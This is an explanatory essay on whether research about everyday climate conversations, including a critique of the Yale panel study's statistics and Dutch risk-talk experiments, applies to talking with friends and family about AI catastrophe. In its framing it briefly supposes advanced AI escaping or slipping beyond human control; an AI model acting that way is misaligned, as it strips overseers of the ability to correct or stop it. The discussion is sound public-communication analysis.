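# How far research on climate conversations applies to AI catastrophe

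## What would it mean to apply climate conversation research to AI catastrophe?

Research on climate conversations is part of climate communication, the field that studies how people learn about global warming and come to care about it. Researchers ask who raises the subject in ordinary life, with whom, and whether anyone thinks or acts differently afterwards. Since about 2023, people who fear a disaster from advanced AI have looked to the climate movement for methods, and several campaign groups now advise their supporters to talk to friends and family, much as climate groups do. But the climate findings may not apply to an AI disaster, which has not happened, because they concern a hazard that people can already feel in hot weather.

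### The terms

AI catastrophe means harm from advanced AI on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes similar wording from a 2024 survey of AI researchers, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Adding mass death extends the term to disasters that humanity survives. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, reduces the worry to two claims: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and there is a good chance that humans will not be able to control what those AIs do.

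People also discuss job losses, deepfake fraud and biased decisions as AI risks, but these fall outside the definition of AI catastrophe. A conversation about AI causing redundancies at a call centre, for example, need not touch on catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety recommends starting with such concerns, arguing that worry about unemployment is often worry about losing control over one's own life.

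A climate conversation is informal talk about global warming between people who know each other, mostly friends and family. The term excludes lectures, news reports and doorstep canvassing. Climate silence is the pattern in which many people care about climate change but few talk about it. *How To Encourage More People to Talk About Climate Change* (Kluger, 2025) connects it with the "spiral of silence", in which people who hear a topic mentioned less are less likely to bring it up, so others hear about it even less. Talking about a topic can also lead others to talk about it, and much of the advice to talk about climate change relies on this possibility.

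### Why campaigners recommend talking to friends and family

One household can do little about climate change, and perhaps less about how a few companies train AI systems. Talking is free and needs no expertise. Orr, Borth and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the climate silence*, call talking about climate change one of the easiest and most important things an individual can do about it. Hayhoe (2018), a climate scientist, gave the best-known version of this advice in *The most important thing you can do to fight climate change*, urging her audience to connect over family, community or religion and to stop rehashing the same data.

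The David Suzuki Foundation, a Canadian environmental group, argues in *How and why to have climate change conversations* that people trust relatives and peers more than scientists or environmental organisations, so a supporter can open minds the organisation cannot reach. According to the *Talking climate handbook* (2019), a guide to everyday conversation from the British charity Climate Outreach, talking about an issue also signals that it matters, because people judge what is important by what their family, friends, colleagues and neighbours discuss.

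Marshall (2016), in *Naming, challenging and breaking the climate silence*, extends the argument to politics. He reasons that people who never mention climate change to friends do not mention it to pollsters either. Politicians then see few votes in the subject and avoid it, and the news media, which take their agenda from daily political debate, leave it out. Marshall, who co-founded Climate Outreach, offers this sequence as his own view, and each step would need separate evidence.

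The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to be able to shut down hazardous AI projects, reasons about AI in nearly the same way. In MIRI's *Take Action*, the "primary call to action" for many readers is to start conversations about extinction risk, because leaders respond to their constituents' views. Yet MIRI also advises supporters to prefer communication that scales, and suggests that a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private conversation with one person. A podcast reaches more people but lacks the personal trust on which climate groups base their case for private conversations.

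### Who proposes to borrow from climate work

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, gives its supporters a climate comparison to use in conversation. *Talking to friends and the public* begins by advising them to start from what the other person already cares about, such as environmental protection. It then suggests saying that climate change became an existential threat because people developed powerful technologies without fully understanding their effects, that AI is at a similar point, and that there may be no second chance to correct course. ControlAI also offers comparisons with bridges, aircraft, facial recognition and early nuclear power.

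The nuclear comparison fits ControlAI's point about timing better than the climate one does, because engineers have to design a reactor's containment and cooling before anyone switches it on. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from around the time of a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, says that each tenth of a degree of warming makes matters somewhat worse, whereas AI might have an unknown threshold beyond which it could escape human control. A listener who takes the climate comparison seriously could reasonably conclude that there will be time to adjust.

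Ben Matthews, who runs a digital marketing agency for non-profits, proposes an AI counterpart to Climate Outreach, which groups the British public by core values, finds out which messages and speakers each group responds to, and shares the results for free. His project, Common Signals, would start with a survey of around 2,000 US adults to test messages about AI and find out whom people trust to deliver them. Matthews sought up to $58,000 for the pilot, or $12,000 for a leaner version, and his funding page showed no bids. He acknowledges that he is not an AI safety insider and considers a null result worth publishing. His plan relies much less on the climate evidence than ControlAI's line does. He would reuse a method but collect new data on attitudes to AI, so the plan could succeed even if none of the climate findings applied to AI.

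In a third proposal, *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner lists five lessons for AI safety. Three concern strategy: advocates should not make everything depend on a single threshold (such as 1.5°C of warming or the arrival of human-level AI), treat adaptation as surrender, or write China off. The other two concern conversation. The campaigner writes that climate advocates spent years on better graphs, technical terms and frightening messages, hoping that people who understood would act. The fear produced denial and helplessness, and personal matters got people to care, such as the school days that a daughter in the Netherlands lost to this summer's weather. The campaigner also warns that a crisis alone changes little, since shock gives way to counter-arguments and the news moves on.

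These are the recollections of someone with long experience, not measurements. The lesson about facts is also in tension with *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, a Yale panel study whose researchers think the facts that friends pass on play a real part in changing beliefs. People also draw different lessons from the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a report on AI activism, quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who concluded in 2023 that what works for climate activists is "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Second Thoughts drew the opposite lesson that year and recommended hopeful messages that give people something constructive to do. Advice to "learn from climate" therefore needs to specify which finding it relies on and what evidence supports that finding.

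The campaigner acknowledges two differences between the cases. Climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of laboratories build the most advanced AI. Restraint is also harder to argue for with AI, because people claim it will cure cancer, which nobody claimed of fossil fuels. Second Thoughts adds a difference that would soon come up in conversation, which is that no instrument measures the risk from AI in the way that instruments measure warming. Successfully preventing a catastrophe may also look no different from an uneventful year.

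### Objections to the comparison

In the United States, many listeners take a view on climate change as a sign of which political side the speaker is on. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI must avoid the polarisation of climate change "at all costs". MIRI gives a similar warning. Both are worried that AI might become polarised, but their concern also counts against ControlAI's line, because someone who thinks climate warnings are exaggerated can then put the AI warning in the same category.

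Writers already compare AI risk with climate risk. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) reproduces part of an essay by Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, who says the alarm over AI resembles the climate alarm of 2015, which also came with a papal encyclical. Cass reports that Donald Trump calls predictions of AI doom a hoax, like predictions of climate doom. Cass thinks neither risk is a hoax, but he uses the comparison to argue for muddling through, which is close to the opposite of what ControlAI wants a listener to take from it.

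Some campaigners think the fear of partisanship is overdone. In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that when an issue is already popular, a partisan who embraces it benefits and the issue does not suffer. The post's example is right-wing users who mocked the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders but still agreed with his opposition to Flock surveillance cameras. This argument is about who supports a cause, and it leaves open whether a speaker should tie that cause to another that half the audience dislikes.

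There is little evidence for another objection, that audiences are tired of climate change. Impakter's *The folly of climate hushing* reports that news coverage of climate change has fallen 38 percent since 2021 and describes leaders who prefer to talk about jobs or clean energy. But editors, executives and politicians made those choices, and they may be avoiding a quarrel rather than responding to a bored public. If listeners are in fact tired of climate change, a speaker who opens with it will face the reluctance behind climate silence before mentioning AI.

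The comparison can also turn into a contest over which threat is bigger. *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (Hopkins, 2026) describes one person calling AI the bigger threat, another finding that absurd and pointing to the fires, and the two spending an hour on things that cannot be compared. Hopkins tries to avoid this by calling climate change more certain and AI sooner, but then argues that attention is scarce and the more urgent danger should have it now. That is still a ranking, and a climate-minded friend would probably notice. ControlAI's line doesn't rank the two, but it calls climate change an existential threat. Second Thoughts sees no plausible scenario in which warming wipes out all human life, so the line can start an argument about climate before the conversation gets to AI.

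These are all reasons not to mention climate change to the listener. A person can still use what climate researchers have learned, for example by listening first and speaking from shared values.

### Four steps of transfer

Transfer means that a finding made about one subject holds for another, here from climate change to AI catastrophe. "Conversation works" is too coarse a finding to carry across in one piece. Before a conversation can change anybody, four things have to happen:

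1. Something starts the conversation. Usually there is a conversation cue, an event or experience that prompts people to raise a subject, and somebody has to act on it.
2. The conversation passes something on, whether a fact, a reason or only the news that the speaker is worried.
3. The listener weighs it against existing views and loyalties, including loyalty to the speaker.
4. Belief, worry or action changes. A change in one need not bring the others with it.

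Suppose that Anna has supper with her father, Peter, during a July heat wave. The kitchen is stifling and Peter grumbles that he has not slept, so they are already talking about the weather. Even then, Anna might not mention climate change. Marshall interviewed people in places that a hurricane or a wildfire had devastated, and some who saw a link with climate change told him that raising it had felt exploitative. But Anna tells Peter that warming makes heat like this more likely, and admits that she worries about her son's summers, which he had not known. Peter remembers hot summers from his youth, votes for a party that opposes fuel taxes and thinks campaigners exaggerate. But he can see the temperature on his kitchen thermometer, and he considers his daughter sensible. He may end the evening a little more convinced or a little more worried. He may do nothing, or he may ask a council candidate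 about shade in the school playground.

When Anna and Peter have supper again in September, nothing in the kitchen suggests an AI catastrophe, so any cue would come from the news. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* opens with one such story. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, has left the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If Peter missed the story, Anna has to raise the subject without a cue or start with the chatbot he uses for recipes, and then the conversation may never get beyond recipes. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* recommends a similar approach, which is to try a current language model, then talk to friends and family and make it a bit more normal to take AI seriously.

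If it does, Anna can tell her father that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and that she is frightened. She has no measurement like the temperature record to show him. Peter weighs what she says against films about robots and a chatbot that has only ever helped him. He may also suspect, as Ball argues, that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. Perhaps he has no party line on AI to fall back on, but if Anna compares it to climate change, she gives him one, and they are back to arguing about fuel taxes. What he could do afterwards is also less clear than it is for climate change. The Center for AI Safety suggests writing to elected representatives, but Peter might come to believe the danger is real and see nothing in his own life to change.

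The AI and climate cases can differ at one step and still be alike at others. If AI gives people fewer occasions to talk, Anna can make one, and what follows may closely resemble the climate case. Or people may talk often about chatbots and resignations without convincing a father who hears it all. A survey of how often people discuss AI is therefore evidence about what starts conversations. To learn whether the talk changed Peter's mind, a researcher would have to ask him what he believes before supper and again some time after.

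## What have studies shown that climate conversations do?

### How rare the conversations are

Most Americans seldom talk about global warming with people they know. For *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and its counterpart at George Mason University interviewed 1,068 adults in April 2026. Although 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming, 69% said they "rarely" or "never" discussed it with family and friends, while 31% did so "occasionally" (27%) or "often" (4%). This was the widest gap between the two groups since 2016. Only 17% heard people they know talk about global warming at least once a month, down from a peak of 25% a few years earlier, and a third never did.

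Many people in Britain also avoid talking about climate change. Zanin (2025), in *How to talk to your friends about climate action*, cites polling in which over half of British adults rarely or never share their opinions on it. Even among people who called global warming extremely important to them, over a third had not had a conversation about it in the previous month, according to *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’*. It may be easy to get some people to talk more. In *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, 58% of respondents said they would talk to friends about climate change if someone trained them, while only 23% had such conversations several times a month or more.

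### The Yale panel study

Matthew Goldberg, a social psychologist at Yale, and three colleagues studied whether conversations about global warming change people's minds. Their paper, *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, uses a panel survey, in which the same people are questioned more than once. A nationally representative sample of 1,263 US adults answered in February and March 2015, and 905 of them (72%) answered again about seven months later. The researchers used a standard statistical method to account for the missing answers.

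Respondents rated how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). To measure perceived scientific agreement, the researchers asked what percentage of climate scientists think that human-caused global warming is happening. Respondents also said whether they believed warming was happening, what mostly caused it, and how worried they were, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). They answered the same questions both times.

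People who talked more in the first survey gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the second than their first estimates would have predicted. The path coefficient from discussion to later perceived agreement was 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.131), and the coefficient from perceived agreement to later discussion was 0.100 (0.042 to 0.156). People whose estimates of agreement rose also became more worried and more certain that warming is happening and human-caused. People whose discussion increased also became more worried, but apart from its link with perceived agreement, increased discussion was not associated with a change in either belief. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that discussion and knowledge of the scientific consensus reinforce each other in a "proclimate social feedback loop".

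### How cross-lagged panel analysis works

These numbers come from cross-lagged panel analysis, in which researchers survey the same people at least twice and test whether one variable predicts later change in another. EDIT Lab's *X for Cross Lag* (2023) describes it as a common way to study associations that may run in both directions. If people who talk more about climate change also know more about the consensus, a single survey cannot show whether they learned about it by talking or talked more because they already knew about it.

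The analysis first predicts each person's later estimate of scientific agreement from that person's earlier estimate. People who started high mostly stay high, and this step takes account of that. It then adds earlier discussion to the prediction and checks whether the prediction improves. Finally it does the same with the two variables swapped. Written out, with *s* and *t* for how far each answer persists over time, the two equations are:

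later agreement = *s* × earlier agreement + 0.080 × earlier discussion + error

later discussion = *t* × earlier discussion + 0.100 × earlier agreement + error

Suppose Peter and his neighbour both guess in March that 60% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The neighbour talks about the climate more than Peter does, and in October the neighbour's guess is higher than Peter's. Because they started with the same guess, the analysis attributes the difference to talking.

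The paths are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A path of 0.080 means that a person who talks one standard deviation more ends up 0.08 standard deviations higher on perceived agreement. If we assume that the standard deviation of those guesses is 25 percentage points, the neighbour's October guess would be 62%, compared with Peter's 60%.

### How small the effect on worry is

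The headline effects in the study are indirect. Discussion raises perceived agreement, and perceived agreement raises worry, so the effect of the first on the last is the product of the two links. The published indirect effect on worry is 0.018. Dividing it by 0.080 gives about 0.225 for the second link:

0.080 × 0.225 = 0.018

A person who talks one standard deviation more therefore becomes 0.018 standard deviations more worried by this route. If a standard deviation of worry is about one step on the four-step scale, that is like one person in 55 moving up a step. The indirect effects on believing that warming is happening (0.015) and that it is human-caused (0.025) are about as small. Effects of this size could still matter if millions of people talked more, but they are probably too small to notice in a single conversation.

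The figure for worry leaves out any effect that talking has in other ways, such as by showing Peter that his daughter is frightened. The published numbers give a rough estimate of 0.07 for the direct link between more discussion and more worry. This is the indirect effect of perceived agreement on worry through discussion, 0.007, divided by 0.100. The estimate is larger than 0.018 but still small.

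By the same arithmetic, the feedback loop is weak. Extra talk raises perceived agreement by 0.080, which then raises later talk by 0.100 of that amount, so one full circuit adds only 0.008 of the original increase, and the effect dies out almost at once. Talk might spread better between people, from Anna to Peter to his neighbour, but a survey of unconnected individuals cannot measure that. The national figures show no sign of a growing loop either, since Americans hear less climate talk now than in 2021.

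### Confidence intervals that look too narrow

The interval for the first path runs from 0.029 to 0.131, about 64% either side of the estimate. A product of two estimates should normally be at least as uncertain, in proportion, as the less certain of the two. Yet the published interval for the effect on worry extends only 28% either side, and the interval for the effect on belief that warming is happening extends only about 10%. The last column below shows how wide the intervals would be if only the first path were uncertain, which is a generous assumption.

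| Outcome | Indirect effect of discussion | Published 95% interval | Interval implied by the first path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is happening | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.016 | 0.005 to 0.025 |
| Warming is human-caused | 0.025 | 0.021 to 0.030 | 0.009 to 0.041 |
| Worry | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.023 | 0.007 to 0.029 |

Errors in the two links could partly cancel and make their product more certain, but in models of this kind the errors are normally close to independent. The other direction of the loop has a second mismatch. Increases in discussion had no significant effect on the belief that warming is happening, but the indirect effect through that link has a published interval of 0.003 to 0.004, which excludes zero. The article explains neither mismatch, and the copy in the US National Library of Medicine's archive carries no correction notice.

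The estimates may be sound, and the effect on worry probably differs from zero, because both of its links do. But the researchers' claim that discussion has stronger indirect effects than perceived agreement, which is why they think campaigners should start with talk, also relies on the narrow intervals. For the belief that warming is happening, they report a test statistic of 13.9 for this comparison, where anything above about 2 is significant. With the wider interval, the statistic drops to about 2 for that belief and below the threshold for worry.

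### Whether talking causes the change

The Los Angeles Times' *Want to do something about global warming?* (2019) told readers that "simply increasing the frequency" of discussions had shifted people's views. But the researchers asked people how much they already talked about global warming and followed up later, without trying to make them talk more.

The measure of conversation is also crude. "Often" may mean weekly to one person and monthly to another, and people who care about the climate may remember more conversations. Respondents did not report what anybody said, or whether they were the one trying to persuade. This last gap matters to campaigners, who want to know how a conversation affects the listener. People who talk a lot about global warming are more likely to be the ones persuading, and they might learn about the scientific consensus by reading up before a conversation.

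Two surveys can establish only part of the order of events. Discussion was measured first, but the second survey measured perceived agreement and worry together, so worry could have raised people's estimates of agreement rather than the reverse. Something outside the model could also have affected both. Pope Francis published his encyclical on the environment in June 2015, between the two surveys. People who already talked about the climate probably followed the coverage more closely, and they could have learned about the consensus there rather than from a friend.

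*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) used simulations to show that the method itself can produce spurious results when people differ in stable ways. Some people are more engaged with the climate than others year after year, and they talk about it more and give higher estimates of agreement. A single survey answer is an imperfect guide to a person's usual estimate, so knowing how much that person talks improves the prediction of their later estimate, even if no conversation ever changed anyone's estimate.

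It is easy to work out how large this false effect could be. Suppose the correlation between talk and perceived agreement is *c*, whether the two answers come from the same survey or from surveys seven months apart, and the correlation between a person's two estimates of agreement is *s*. If talk has no influence at all, the analysis will still produce a path of

*c* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *c*²)

With *c* at 0.22 and *s* at 0.65, the result is 0.081, almost exactly the published path coefficient. Both values are made up, though neither would be surprising in a survey. Stable differences between people could therefore produce all of the Yale result, but this example doesn't show that the result is spurious.

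Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a model with a "random intercept", which gives each person their own long-run average. The model then tests whether someone who talks more than usual later gives a higher estimate than usual. It needs at least three surveys, so two waves from 2015 are not enough for this test. Lucas (2023) argues that the older method is almost never the right choice. Others defend it, including in a preprint that replies to Lucas, *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports their argument that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences.

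That defence gives little support to advice to talk more. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend that researchers first define the effect they want to estimate, then choose a design to suit it. Here the effect is how a listener changes when somebody raises a subject that would not otherwise have come up. A researcher could estimate it well by randomly choosing who raises the subject.

### Who talks about climate change

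A larger set of studies examines what predicts whether people talk about climate change. Orr and colleagues used three waves of the same US survey programme, with more than 3,000 people in total. According to their abstract, people discuss global warming more if they are worried, feel at risk, see it in the media, perceive scientific consensus, or have friends and family who act on it and expect them to act. The last two are social norms, and they were weak in April 2026, when 39% of Americans thought their family and friends considered it at least moderately important that they take action.

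Kluger's account of the study conflicts with its abstract on whether belief in a scientific consensus predicts discussion. Kluger reports that it was one of three variables that did not, and quotes Orr suggesting that it might work indirectly, by making people worry. The abstract lists perceived consensus among the significant predictors. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, the study is weak support for the Yale path from perceived agreement to conversation. Kluger also writes that the analysis determined whether these factors led to the discussions, but it compared answers that people gave in the same survey, so conversations may cause worry as well as result from it.

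Other studies also link climate conversations with norms. Latkin, Dayton and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Climate Change Action Communication Modalities in the United States*, studied 599 Americans to whom climate change was very or extremely important. Some had talked to family or friends about climate action in the past month. Compared with those who never had, they tended to know more people who took such action or would encourage it, and they reported more distress about the climate. Tian, Zheng and Sun (2023), in *Fostering public climate change discussions from a social interaction perspective*, surveyed 1,169 people in China and found that norms predicted discussion best, both among people who took climate change seriously and among those who took it less seriously.

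The Chinese result is weaker evidence than it sounds because its two measures overlap. Respondents said how often they discussed "environment-related topics" with family or friends, and the measure of norms was how much their family or friends took part in such discussions. If Peter talks about the environment with his friend Anna, his answers to both questions go up.

People may also stay quiet because they misjudge what others think. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, treat this "pluralistic ignorance" as a barrier to discussion. In later work with other colleagues, Geiger found that people who received information about climate change felt more able to discuss it and then did so more often. Tian and colleagues describe this study as a natural experiment. It is evidence that preparing people leads them to talk more, but not that the extra conversations affect the people they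 talk to.

### Experiments with families and friends

*Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a test of family conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 26 science teachers in coastal North Carolina either to teach a climate curriculum or to teach as usual. In the climate curriculum, children aged 10 to 14 did four classroom activities and a local field project, and interviewed their parents about changes in the weather, but nobody from the project taught the parents.

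Parents and children rated their concern on a scale from −8 to +8 at the start and end of the school year. Concern rose 2.05 points more among children who took the curriculum than among those who didn't. The corresponding difference among parents was 4.29 points, which is large on this scale. It is strange that the effect on parents was about twice as large, since the children were supposed to be influencing them.

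The size of this effect is hard to trust for several reasons. Five teachers dropped out, citing teaching time lost to Hurricane Matthew, and four of them were in the curriculum group. The final analysis covered 292 parents in 238 families, about 43% of the households that could have taken part. The published effect size for parents (Cohen's *f*² of 0.422, which counts as large) measures how well the whole statistical model fits, including parents' starting concern and their politics. The curriculum's own standardised coefficient, 0.217, is a better guide, though it leaves out any effect the curriculum had through the child's concern.

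Lawson and colleagues also report that fathers and conservative parents gained most and that daughters persuaded better than sons, but the paper's own standard errors do not support these findings. A coefficient usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and these three are 1.1, 1.8 and 1.4 times theirs.

The role of talk itself is even less certain. Each step up a five-step scale of family discussion, from "never" to "three times or more", was associated with 0.4 points more concern, or about 1.6 points from one end of the scale to the other. But the researchers did not assign families to talk, and parents who were already becoming concerned might have brought up the subject more. The random assignment shows that a package of lessons, fieldwork and an interview affected parents at home. Conversation is a likely route, but seeing the homework may also have influenced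 parents. A hurricane may also have prompted some of the families' conversations.

Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that children are especially persuasive. *Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation* compared children with adults as spokespeople for environmental messages and found the children no more effective. Both results could still be right, because parents may respond differently to their own daughter than to a child spokesperson.

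McGrath (2025), in *Disagreement Among Friends*, studied pairs more like Anna and Peter: friends or relatives, one sceptical about climate change and the other a climate advocate. They read chapters of a popular book and met by video once a week for four weeks, using a written guide to agree on a shared goal and ask each other questions. Afterwards the sceptics' views had moved towards the advocates', with statistically significant shifts on four of six questions. The largest shift was on how high a priority climate action should be for the president and Congress, and it was still there three months later. The sceptics' willingness to change their own lifestyles hardly increased, and any gain had disappeared by then.

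The study had 16 participants, in eight pairs. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Can Conversations with Friends Bridge the Partisan Divide on Climate Change?* describes the study without giving that number. There was no comparison group, so the book alone might have produced the change, or the sceptics might have given friendlier answers to researchers they had come to know. Sceptics who sign up for four climate discussions with a friend are also unusually willing to listen. McGrath cites research by Carlson and Settle, who found that Americans avoid political disagreement with people close to them mainly to protect the relationship. The guide may have removed the risk to the relationship that keeps most such conversations from starting.

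Two other experiments assigned people to conversations with a chatbot or a stranger. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. Some then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to address it, some discussed an irrelevant topic, and some discussed an irrelevant topic and then read about the scientific consensus. Only the conversation about the reservation made people significantly less convinced of it, although both that conversation and the consensus information improved general attitudes. This suggests that answering a person's own objection can weaken it when a statement of expert agreement does not, which would be useful to know for AI, where there is no comparable expert consensus to cite. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research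 assistants read a script to 158 US residents on their doorsteps. The residents' beliefs shifted, but a scripted visit from a stranger has little in common with a conversation between people who know each other.

None of this work from 2025 and 2026 repeats the Yale panel with new people, and a repeat with three or more waves would be more useful than another survey of who talks. It would also be useful to run it outside the United States, because the Yale panel, the North Carolina families, McGrath's pairs and the doorstep visits are all American. Latkin and colleagues mention a study in northern Canada that linked talking with family and friends to habits such as recycling and eating less beef, but it found only a correlation, and the Chinese survey measured only how much people talk. Conversations that have to overcome party loyalty in the United States may face a different obstacle, or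 none, in a country where the parties agree on climate change.

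## Does talking about a risk work the same way for every hazard?

Researchers call everyday conversation between lay people about a hazard "risk talk", and they have studied it for diseases, drinking, floods, nuclear power and many other hazards. *Making sense of risk together* (Perlstein, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, reviews earlier research, adds three studies of Dutch adults, and concludes that risk talk varies greatly with the hazard. The climate findings may therefore not be a reliable guide to conversations about AI catastrophe.

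### What sixty earlier studies found

Perlstein looked for research published before 2022 on whether talk about a hazard is correlated with risk perception, meaning how likely or serious people think the hazard is. The 60 studies that qualified covered only dangers to life or health, and none was about AI. Nineteen were about infectious diseases, six about natural hazards and six about nuclear risks.

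Of the 37 studies that measured a correlation, 32 reported at least one significant positive link, so that people who talked more also saw more danger. Twelve reported at least one significant negative link, and 16 at least one link that was not significant. The counts overlap because many studies tested several links. These standardised coefficients from Perlstein's appendix give an idea of the spread:

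| Hazard | Link between talk and perceived risk |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 (risk to oneself) | 0.35 |
| Heavy drinking among students | 0.28 |
| Haze in Singapore | 0.21 |
| Nuclear radiation, surveyed in Belgium | 0.12 |
| Shale gas | 0.08 |
| Nuclear power | 0.05 |
| A planned biological research facility | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Skin cancer (risk to oneself) | −0.30 |

Perlstein sees a rough pattern in which people who talk about a risk tend to see it as less dangerous when it is thrilling or rewarding, and as more dangerous when it is something like pollution or nuclear power. Students at a South African university encouraged each other to have risky sex partly because it was exciting, and Australians on a travel forum treated sexually transmitted disease as part of the allure of Thailand. But both examples come from qualitative studies, and quantitative results fit the pattern less well.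 Students who talked with friends about heavy drinking saw it as more of a threat. In a rural Chinese village, researchers tested about 40 links between talk and the perceived danger of droughts, wildfires, floods and similar hazards. Only three were significant, and in all three more talk went with less perceived danger, even though these hazards are not thrilling or rewarding. Findings about one weather hazard may therefore not hold even for another.

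Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the Yale panel study, because researchers did not assign people to talk. Perlstein counts three experiments that could show cause and effect. In one, group discussion of sea-level rise increased concern by about a third of a standard deviation. In another, discussion of leprosy in an Indian city reduced fear of the disease, probably by correcting false beliefs. Both sessions also included some teaching, so they were not much like everyday conversation.

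The remaining experiment was about basketball player Magic Johnson's announcement that he was HIV-positive. Discussing the news made people less concerned about their own risk of AIDS (−0.30), but a survey by the same researchers had found a small positive link between discussion and concern (0.11). A survey and an experiment on the same subject can give opposite results, so every correlation in the table warrants caution.

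### Talk may strengthen existing views

The study of the biological research facility suggests why results differ so much. The more residents talked about the plan, the more worried they became if they saw more risks than benefits in it, and the less worried they became if they saw more benefits. These opposite trends could cancel out, which may be why frequency of talk alone predicted almost nothing.

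Research on AIDS in Kenya and Malawi supports the same conclusion. Talking about AIDS was associated with more worry in social networks with at least one very worried member, but not in networks where everyone thought the risk was low. In Malawi, people with more unworried contacts were less worried.

Perlstein suggests that worried people talk about a risk more, and that talking then reinforces their worry. This is a plausible reading of a few studies, but it has not yet been tested. Researchers could test it by comparing discussion groups whose members are all worried, all unworried or mixed.

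It is also unclear what this implies for a pair who disagree, such as Anna and Peter. The facility study found that people who had talked to an opponent saw more risk and people who had talked to a supporter saw less, even after controlling for their initial attitudes. That result suggests Peter would move towards his daughter's view, as the sceptics in McGrath's small study did. The hardening probably happens mostly among people who agree with each other, as friends often do.

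People may also adjust what they say to fit in. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people who thought others saw little danger from radiation toned down what they would tell them. A worried person with unworried friends could therefore leave those friends thinking there is not much to worry about.

### Whom people want to talk to

Perlstein and two colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary options whose features vary at random. In August 2024 they showed 1,201 Dutch adults eight pairs of conversations about a risk and asked which conversation in each pair they would rather take part in. Each conversation had seven attributes: the topic, and the other person's gender, relationship to the respondent, closeness, knowledge, concern and motive. For example, a respondent might choose between a very close relative who wants them to take more precautions against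 floods and a colleague who only wants to exchange information about floods.

The attributes varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a conversation, averaged over the others. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Attribute of the conversation | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Very well-informed partner | Not well informed | +21 |
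| Very close partner | Not close | +10 |
| Relative | Colleague or fellow student | +8 |
| Friend | Colleague or fellow student | +4 |
| Wants to exchange information | Wants you to take more precautions | +9 |
| Wants to feel less anxious | Wants you to take more precautions | +6 |
| Wants you to take fewer precautions | Wants you to take more precautions | −5 |
| Fairly concerned | Not concerned | +2 (not significant) |
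| Very concerned | Not concerned | −2 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | +3 |
| Infectious diseases | Floods | +7 |
| Lifestyle diseases | Floods | +5 |
| Pesticides | Floods | −2 (not significant) |

Respondents always had to pick one of two conversations, so the average chance of a conversation being chosen was 50%. An effect of 21 points means they chose an uninformed partner about 37% of the time and a very well-informed one about 58% of the time.

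The preference for a moderately concerned partner is much weaker. Neither "somewhat" nor "fairly" concerned differs significantly from "not concerned" (*p* = 0.08 and 0.06). The gap between "fairly" and "very" concerned partners is larger, at about four points, and may be real, but the published tests don't cover it because they compare each level only with "not concerned".

People who already saw a lot of danger in the four topics were more willing than others to talk to someone very concerned (by 4 points) and to someone who wanted them to take more precautions (by 5). Perlstein and colleagues suspect a cycle in which worried people seek each other out and become more worried. If so, a frightened speaker will do best with listeners who need the least persuading.

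Being his daughter helps Anna, but being well informed counts for about twice as much as being close, and Peter may not think she knows much about AI. Her wish to persuade him could also put him off. But the two least popular motives in the experiment were to get people to take more precautions, or fewer, against a danger to themselves, such as a flood. Peter could take hardly any precautions against an AI catastrophe, so a request to write to a politician might not put him off in the same way.

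Respondents chose between descriptions, and nobody observed a conversation. Perlstein and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have picked well-informed partners because that seemed the sensible answer, and that people are not always good at telling who is well informed. The topics also did not include AI. Since the topic alone shifted choices by up to nine points, we can't infer from this experiment how many people would choose to talk about AI.

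### Risks that people regard as normal

A normalised risk is one that most people around you accept as an ordinary part of life. In Leiden University's *What do sushi, climbing and smoking having in common?* (2026), an interview about the dissertation, Perlstein says people are more willing to weigh the pros and cons of smoking than drinking, climbing than skiing, and eating a raw egg than eating sushi. When a risk is less accepted, people want to find out what their friends and family think of it.

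The evidence comes from 1,329 people in the same Dutch survey. On a scale from 0 to 10, average readiness to talk was higher for smoking (6.5) than for alcohol (5.7), for climbing (6.2) than for skiing (5.4), and for raw egg (5.3) than for sushi (4.5). But respondents also thought the less accepted activity in each pair was more dangerous, which could by itself explain why they were readier to discuss it.

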